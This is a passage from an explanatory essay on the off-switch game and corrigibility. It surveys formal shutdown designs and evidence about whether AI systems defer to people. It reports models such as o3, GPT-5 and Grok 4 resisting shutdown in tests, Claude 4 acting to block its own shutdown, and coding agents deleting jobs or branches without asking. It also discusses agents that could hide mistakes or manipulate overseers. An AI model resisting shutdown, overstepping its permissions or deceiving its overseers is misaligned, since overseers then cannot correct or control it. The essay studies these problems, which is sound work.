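where η is again the size of the noise in her decisions. The proof rewrites Δ, for positive μ, as an average over a bell curve centred on μ − σ²/(2η). The quantity being averaged is equally large and opposite in sign on either side of zero, so Δ changes sign exactly when the centre of the curve passes zero. With σ = 1 and η = 1, the agent defers as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

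In the simplest example, an agent's action has a mean value of 0.4, so the agent defers to the human when the other agent is off. If both agents act, the human gains a bonus of 0.15, perhaps because the two actions complement each other. When the other agent acts, this agent's action therefore adds 0.55 on average, which is over the limit, so it acts directly too. If both agents have the same belief, each is right to bypass the human as long as it expects the other to do so. Without the bonus, the values of the two actions would simply add up, so the other agent's behaviour would make no difference and both would defer.

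In their other main example, two advertising campaigns share a budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second. Each agent runs one campaign, expects it to be worth 0.48 on its own, and expects the other to be worth −0.48. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 acts directly | Agent 2 defers | Agent 2 switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts directly** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
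| **Agent 1 defers** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches itself off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to defer, by an expected payoff of 0.49 to 0.48. If both are deferring, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10, and agent 1 has no reason to return to deferring. Both agents bypass the manager because, if asked, she might run only the other agent's campaign. Yet both would expect a better result if they both deferred.

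The agents in this example want the same thing but disagree about the facts, so at least one must be wrong. The bonus example doesn't depend on such a disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining two actions, and regard simple addition as the special case. Their agents choose at the same time, can't talk to each other and don't learn from each other's behaviour. Communication might let them agree to defer, but it might also let them mislead each other.

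These failures also depend on the human's errors. If she is rational and there is no communication cost, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other agent does, because she picks the best of the options left to her. A communication cost can bring the failures back. In the bonus example with a rational human, her answer is worth 0.23 to an agent working alone but only 0.18 once the other agent acts. If she bears a communication cost of 0.2 per answer, either agent would ask her if it were running alone, but neither asks if it expects the other to act.

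## Can an agent be designed to keep its switch whatever a message costs?

An agent that defers only because it is unsure of human preferences may stop deferring when it becomes more certain or when communication costs rise. Several researchers have therefore tried to give agents goals that make them respect the switch regardless of how useful the human's answer is.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

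Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictured someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or of the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to try.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a three-step model. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed, and it should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any successors it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

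Suppose a robot's task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The robot can prevent or cause a press, but doing either reduces the task's value by 1. The designer could give the robot a fixed reward for shutting down, but the size is hard to get right. If the reward is 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and preventing a press is worth 9. If the reward is 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and causing a press is worth 20. Soares and colleagues warn that a robot with too large a reward might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press the button.

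After a press, the indifference method instead gives the robot the reward it would have expected without one. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not the programmers press it, and interfering is worth 9. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press and won't give up any reward, however small, to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, the robot also won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown system working. Suppose it is writing control software for construction machines, and including a function that stops them when the programmers press the button would lower its utility by 0.01. The robot expects a utility of 9.99 with the function and 10 without it, because the compensation cancels any penalty for machines that keep running after a press. It therefore leaves the function out, and when the programmers press the button, the robot shuts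 down but the machines keep running.

The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation after tails is also 10. This makes the plan worth 10 however the coin lands.

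A similar distortion affects the meeting example if a refusal counts as a press. The assistant expects as much from a refusal as from an approval, so asking a rational human is worth 1 − c to it, where c is the cost of asking. Acting directly is worth 0.8, so the assistant asks as long as c is below 0.2. Indifference therefore raises the threshold from 0.1, where an ordinary agent stops asking. But an assistant that is certain the change is good compares 1 − c with 1, so it moves the meeting without asking if there is any cost.

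### Why a useful agent cares about the button

Without such compensation, an agent will usually care whether anyone presses the button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about this.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it has any preference between the outcomes with and without a press, it tries to bring about the one it prefers. The proof needs six conditions, most of which sound harmless. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The agent must also care only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself.

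The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover up to five facts in a run and always prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, short or long. Suppose it can also compare any two outcomes, a condition called completeness. Then it can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run. If it were indifferent between the short run and two long runs, it would have to be indifferent between those two as well, but it prefers the one with more facts. So of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, it can be indifferent about at most 6. For each of the other 30, it has a reason to prevent a press or cause one.

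The third theorem concerns patient agents, which will accept less now for more later. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, so designers can't count on such losses to deter it from tampering with the button. They could make the agent impatient, but that would also make it less useful.

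Thornley's first theorem is consistent with the earlier result about a rational human because it assumes that tampering changes only the chance of a press, not what the agent can expect if no press comes. That assumption fails with a rational human, because the meeting moves only when the change suits her if the assistant leaves the decision to her, but moves regardless if it disables the switch. The theorem therefore applies to buttons like the one operated by lightning, whose presses carry no information about U.

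Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a similar objection using the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing could end badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it defies them.

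The point about evidence is the off-switch game's argument, so it weakens if the agent thinks people often stop it by mistake. The point about respect depends on whether designers can instil enough respect, which Thornley doubts. If they train an agent not to block the button, it may learn to avoid only the methods they tested, and later use a decoy button or a misleading argument. Its aversion to blocking the button may also be too weak to outweigh a gain much larger than any in training. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right for emphatic warnings, but people often want to stop a machine before they are sure anything is wrong.

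Thornley suggested giving up completeness. According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues followed this up in 2026 by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, the agents chose run lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of value. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins.

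This design also leaves communication costs unchanged. Between runs of the same length, the agent still prefers the one with higher utility, so it would skip a question if the communication cost exceeded the value of the answer.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's final goal. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. The obvious danger, which Soares and colleagues described, is that the agent would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

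### Ranking deference above everything else

Designers can also rank the agent's aims. Under lexicographic priority, the agent compares its options by the highest-ranked aim and considers the next one only to break a tie. Dictionaries order words the same way, so "azure" comes before "baby" because "a" comes before "b", whatever the later letters are.

In the meeting example, each option can be represented by a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the human gets to decide and 0 if she doesn't, and the second is the expected utility. With human error ε and message cost c, deferring gives (1, 0.9 − ε − c) and acting directly gives (0, 0.8). An agent that compares the first numbers before the second will defer however large c is. A finite bonus for deferring can't guarantee this. With a bonus of 3 for deferring to a rational human, the agent would still act directly once c exceeded 3.1.

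This guarantee can leave the human worse off than if she had no assistant. If c is 1, each question takes away as much value as a good meeting change adds, and she averages −0.1 per proposal. The assistant also waits if she is asleep, and asks her even if she answers at random. Designers could apply the rule only to actions that might do serious harm, but they would then have to specify which actions those are.

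Strict ranking can also stop the agent from doing anything except checking its switch. If the top aim is to make the switch as likely as possible to work, one more safety check that raises the probability from 99.9999% to 99.99991% outranks every task the agent has. Soares and colleagues anticipated this, warning that an agent told to preserve its shutdown system above all else might spend its resources verifying it again and again.

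### A shutdown order that outranks every task

In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues give top priority to the narrower goal of following the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. Each option in their game pairs a task with either shutting down or staying on. The agent should never block a shutdown the human has ordered or cause one she hasn't. Its preferences about tasks should also be independent of its preference about shutdown, because an emergency stop should work the same way whatever the agent is doing.

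Independence means that the agent's utility is the sum of one number for being on or off and another for the task. If being on always gets the higher number, the agent has a reason to resist an order to shut down, and if being off always does, it has a reason to shut down without an order. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the design can work only if the number for being on or off depends on the human's current instruction.

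The bonus for following the instruction must also be larger than anything the agent could gain by ignoring it. Suppose the bonus is 5, each remaining task is worth 1, and shutting down means doing none of them. With four tasks left the agent obeys, but with six it gains 6 by carrying on and only 5 by shutting down. No fixed bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the agent would value a good task and a better one equally.

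Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single utility with a pair of numbers, ranking the instruction first and the task second. This gives up the Archimedean property, which rules out one value being infinitely larger than another. Their argument depends on the total value of the tasks having no limit. If designers cap that total, a large enough finite bonus will make the agent obey whenever it knows the result of each choice. When it doesn't know the results, it may still risk disobeying. With a bonus of 100, for example, it would accept a 0.5% chance of failing to obey in exchange for a gain of 1.

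This ranking is much less work for the human than a rule to ask about everything, because it doesn't require her to answer any questions. But it also doesn't require the agent to ask before acting. The agent's uncertainty and the cost of asking still affect the second number, to which Benavoli and colleagues apply their earlier results about deferring. An assistant built this way could move a meeting without permission, though it would shut down if she told it to.

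The agent would also have a reason to avoid being told to shut down. Suppose obeying a shutdown order gives (1, 0), while carrying on without one gives (1, 0.8). The first numbers are equal, so the second numbers decide, and the agent does better if the human never gives the order. It might therefore hide a mistake that would lead her to give it. Benavoli and colleagues' model leaves this out because the human sends her instruction before the agent does anything.

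Soares and colleagues had already argued that penalties for deception won't solve this kind of problem. An agent that still gains by deceiving its programmers will look for methods the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Five aims in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate aims, in this order:

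1. **Defer.** The agent scores +1 for asking and −1 for acting directly or switching itself off.
2. **Keep the switch working.** It loses points if it changes the chance that the switch works.
3. **Tell the truth.** It scores +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Limit side effects.** It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **Do the task.** It scores the task's utility, which can't go above a cap B or below −B.

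The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores rather than ranking them strictly, as in Benavoli and colleagues' design. Finite weights can have the same effect as a strict ranking because the task score is capped. For example, if B is 1 and any side effect deducts a full point, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions.

With these weights, asking about the meeting earns 7 and acting directly loses 7. If the middle three aims score the same either way and the human is rational, asking scores 14.1 − c more than acting directly. Nayebi's game has no cost of asking. If a designer added one to the task utility, the cap would keep it from outweighing the reward for deference. The human would still bear the full cost, but the agent would ignore any part of it above the cap.

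Nayebi's first theorem is that, in a single round, every optimal agent asks the human, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and within those limits does the task as well as it can. This holds whatever private information the players have and however often the human errs. The result is less surprising given that the agent gets its largest reward for asking, whereas in the original off-switch game it asks because the human's answer helps her.

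Since the agent loses points for switching itself off, it has to ask even about actions it expects to be bad. If a meeting change is good with probability 0.1 and the human errs 15% of the time, asking is worth −0.05 to her on average, so she would do better if the agent dropped the idea.

Nayebi also proves that an obedient agent can leave the human worse off. To rule this out, Nayebi's theorem on net benefit assumes that having the agent off is worth at least 0 on average, and that the human always presses the switch when, given what she knows, she expects the action to be worse than shutdown. It is harder for her to stay this vigilant if the agent asks about everything.

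### What learning and planning errors do to the guarantee

A real agent would have to learn at least some of these scores, and it wouldn't plan perfectly. Nayebi's second theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that the agent fails to ask, lies or causes side effects in a single round. With the weights above, the bound is about 2.3 × (planning error + 4 × learning error). If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 12%.

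Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible situation. Such a limit is much harder to establish, because the average error can be small even when the error in a rare emergency is large.

Nayebi's revised version, presented at a workshop in January 2026, extends the guarantee to many rounds and to copies of the agent that inherit its aims. The theorem assumes that the agent's safety margins, the amounts by which safe choices score higher than the alternatives in a single round, are larger than anything at stake in later rounds. But the later rounds carry the same large weights. Even with the best choice of weights, the agent's largest possible loss in a round is at least five times its smallest margin. Nayebi's condition then requires each round to count for less than one eleventh as much as the round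 before. An agent this impatient would hardly plan ahead, and by Thornley's argument it wouldn't be very useful.

The limit on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because a late mistake lowers the discounted total so little that an almost optimal planner might still make it. If each round counts for one twentieth as much as the one before, the limit for five rounds is at least 168,000 times the limit for one. A 12% limit for one round would then be far above 100% for five, so it would guarantee nothing.

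The theorem's guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is even weaker. It applies only if every safe situation yields an expected task utility of at least B, which is also the most a task can yield. Even if they all yield exactly B, the condition allows no learning or planning error.

In July 2025, Nayebi called this "the first implementable framework" for corrigibility. In the 2026 version, Nayebi calls it the first complete formal solution but adds that it is not ready to use with current language models. The single-round theorem usefully specifies what to reward, but the many-round theorem offers little assurance about an agent that plans ahead.

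### Who writes the top aim?

Benavoli and colleagues explain why an agent may not learn the right top aim from people's choices. Suppose the human preferred shutdown in 70% of the recorded examples, but the data don't include the instruction she gave each time. The agent learns that she generally prefers shutdown, so it switches itself off even when she wants it running. If the data include her instructions but there are too few examples, the agent may learn to obey during some tasks and not others. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that designers build in the top aim and let the agent learn only her preferences about tasks. They leave how to do this to future work.

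A designer who writes the aim by hand has to define "shut down", which is difficult. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it stops all its machines at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, part of the agent must keep running for days. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown order is still much easier to specify than a rule such as "do not kill". Any car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that ranked that rule first might refuse to drive to get coffee.

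They also assume that the human can make mistakes about tasks but not about shutdown. A car built on this principle would stop whenever its toddler passenger pressed the button. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless stop does. If it does 1 unit of harm and a necessary stop prevents 1,000, obeying every order is worthwhile as long as more than one order in 1,001 is necessary. If the car is on a motorway and a needless stop also does 1,000 units of harm, more than half of the orders must be necessary. Benavoli and colleagues propose making it safe to stop. For example, an aircraft can obey an order to switch off its autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

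The model does not check who sent an instruction, so an attacker could forge one. A forged shutdown order does no more harm than any other needless shutdown. An attacker could do more damage by replacing the human's shutdown order with an instruction to stay on. The design gives both instructions the same top priority, so the agent would rank staying on above everything else. Designers could avoid this by giving top priority only to shutdown orders, but the agent might sometimes switch itself off when the human wanted it running.

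An attacker might also rewrite the agent's aims. Nayebi proves that no computer program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether a modified agent will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that passes could still disable its switch on the next step.

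## Do present AI systems behave like the agent in the game?

The agent in the game holds an explicit belief about one person's utility and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that belief. Developers instead train a language model first to predict text, and then to produce answers and actions that people or automatic graders rate highly. A model that asks before deleting a file may in effect be weighing the chance that its user objects, or it may have learned only that asking is rated highly.

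Overman and Bayati draw this distinction for their own model, which reduces to the original off-switch game if the human always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the agent down. Even then, their agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure of the human's preferences. So tests of language models provide only indirect evidence about the theory. They can show whether a model leaves a switch alone, and perhaps whether it asks in the situations where the game's agent would ask, but not why it does so.

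### Shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

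In this version, the models had a task to finish and no sign that the shutdown was related to whether the task was worth finishing. The shutdown was therefore much like the switch pressed by lightning, which even an agent unsure of human preferences has no reason to tolerate. Thorstad doesn't find the result surprising either.

The next versions are harder to explain away because they included an instruction to allow the shutdown, which is direct evidence of what the user wants. With that instruction in the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

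Benavoli and colleagues also report that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt. A system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, which are normally supposed to outrank the user's, but most of the models tested evidently did not rank them that way. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that designers could give the system prompt strict priority, as in their own design for shutdown orders.

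Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. According to Thorstad, the models stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more after learning this. Much of the original resistance therefore looks like a poor resolution of conflicting instructions, though equally unclear instructions in real use could cause the same problem.

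Thorstad adds that the task was harmless, that this is a single study of a single task, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The last point holds only for the versions with an explicit instruction, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten without one. Claude 4 also resisted shutdown in an experiment by Lynch and colleagues. It could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it acted to prevent this.

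All these models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the rates may not hold for current models. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) lists some of the later work. Migliarini and colleagues look for self-preservation bias by swapping the model's role in decisions about replacing software, and Potter and colleagues study models that act to preserve another model. The steering paper uses a very small model that must choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios.

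In a 2023 study using questionnaires, Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased the expressed preference for avoiding shutdown. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it does when given a real task and a real off switch.

### What a direct test would need

In the game, an agent should defer more when it is less sure what the human wants, when the human makes fewer errors, and when communication costs are lower. Schlatter and colleagues varied the wording and position of an instruction, but did not vary any of these three quantities.

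Researchers could test this more directly with the meeting example. They could give a model evidence that a change would suit the user with probability 60%, 90% or 99%, tell it how often she misreads requests (ε), and set a communication cost for each reply (c). Under the earlier rule for equal stakes, the agent should ask only if the probabilities of a good outcome and a bad one are both greater than ε + c. At 90%, it should stop asking once ε + c is more than 0.1. A model that asked equally often above and below that threshold would not be behaving like the agent in the game.

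Dong and colleagues' agents respond to the cost of asking a question, but only because the researchers programmed the calculation into them. Their results don't show what a model would do without that calculation.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses prompts in which a model loses points by avoiding human oversight. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of oversight, whose length is rated from 0 to 10. A model that only maximizes points picks 3 however long the period is, while one that switches to 2 when the period gets long gives up a point to avoid oversight. Another version replaces oversight with a shutdown.

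These prompts test the reverse of the game's question, though, because the points are fixed and the human can't correct a bad choice. Her oversight can't improve the score, so by the game's reasoning an agent should never give up points for it. The prompts can show an aversion to oversight, but not whether a model would seek oversight when a human's judgement could help.

### When coding agents ask

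Ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some evidence. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex goals, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures repeated by the software company Cosmic.

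Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists why Claude Code stopped and why people interrupted it. Of Claude Code's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In such cases the person knows something the agent doesn't, which is when an agent in the game has most reason to ask.

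The pattern fits the prediction that uncertainty leads to questions, but only weakly supports it. Complex tasks differ from simple ones in many ways besides the agent's uncertainty. For example, more may be at stake, which makes an answer more valuable even if the agent is just as confident. Darwin AI also says that Anthropic trains Claude to recognise its uncertainty and ask, so the behaviour may reflect that training more than any weighing of costs.

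The agent also sometimes acts when it could easily have asked first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal incident log. When one user asked the agent to cancel a job, it searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. It issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

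In both cases the harm could have been large and the user could have answered briefly. An agent with a sensible belief about what the user wanted would have asked. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, and distinguishes it from honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach. In the game's terms, both kinds of error are failures of the agent's belief about U. The incidents don't show how common such failures are, because an incident log omits the times when the agent asked.

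### What people do with the questions

Claude Code's permission prompts differ from its requests for clarification because the software requires them. In manual mode, the agent must wait for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, whether or not the model is unsure. We can therefore learn little from the prompts about the model's willingness to defer, but a good deal about the human who answers them.

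Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

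Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The test environment may have made them less careful than they would be with their own files, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

These figures can go straight into the earlier example of an action worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. If the human never refuses a good action, asking her prevents an average harm of 0.5 multiplied by her chance of catching the bad one:

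| Who checks the action | Chance of catching a bad one | Value of the check, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| A rational human | 100% | 0.500 |
| A tester early in a session | 17% | 0.085 |
| A tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.025 |

If asking costs 0.05, the agent should ask the tester early in the session and stop asking later. If she also refused 3% of the good actions, at a loss of about 0.03, her late answers would have negative value even if asking cost nothing. The models of costly asking treat the human's error rate ε and the cost c as separate numbers, but here each question makes later answers less reliable, and that damage is part of the question's cost.

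People seem to review larger requests more carefully. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which fits the earlier suggestion of using a few checkpoints instead of asking at every step. But some of those rejections may be mistaken, and plans may give people more to disagree with than single commands do.

### People who switch the questions off

The agent in the game decides whether to bypass the human, but in Claude Code, users often make that decision themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Citing the autonomy study, the technology site The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do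 so in more than 40%.

Anthropic also reports that among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its alternative to approving every step, users completed about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). If fewer interruptions explained the whole difference, approving every step would reduce a programmer's output by a fifth. The true reduction may well be smaller, since the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

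Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a second AI system that checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic used in the experiment with testers. In the example above, that would make its check worth 0.445, more than five times as much as a tester's check early in a session, and it takes none of the user's time. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant confirmation, but notes that it still lets 11% through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which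 has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs.

The classifier may recognise danger better than a tired person does, but it has to infer what that person wants. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent, when asking the user would have settled the matter. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite its history.

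Users still have an off switch. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, they can pause or stop the agent at any time. How much this protects them depends on whether someone notices a bad action before it is finished. In the autonomy study, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and few people watch a screen for that long.

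### Written rules about shutdown

Developers have begun to write rules that require AI models to accept shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to train its models on the resulting code. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

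Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks the company tracks, including the possibility that people can no longer reliably shut a model down.

The draft code doesn't rely on the model being unsure what people want. If every violation is a failure, success at the task can't make up for resisting a shutdown. This is close to the strict ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose. But their proof assumes an agent with this ranking built in, while Microsoft will have to train it into the model, which may produce something weaker.

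*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. It plays a central part in their training, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. In the shutdown test, Grok 4 still resisted in most runs after being plainly told to comply, which shows how wide the gap between intended and actual behaviour can be.

An agent could obey a rule against resisting shutdown and still delete a stranger's job on a shared cluster without asking. The same is true of the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose.
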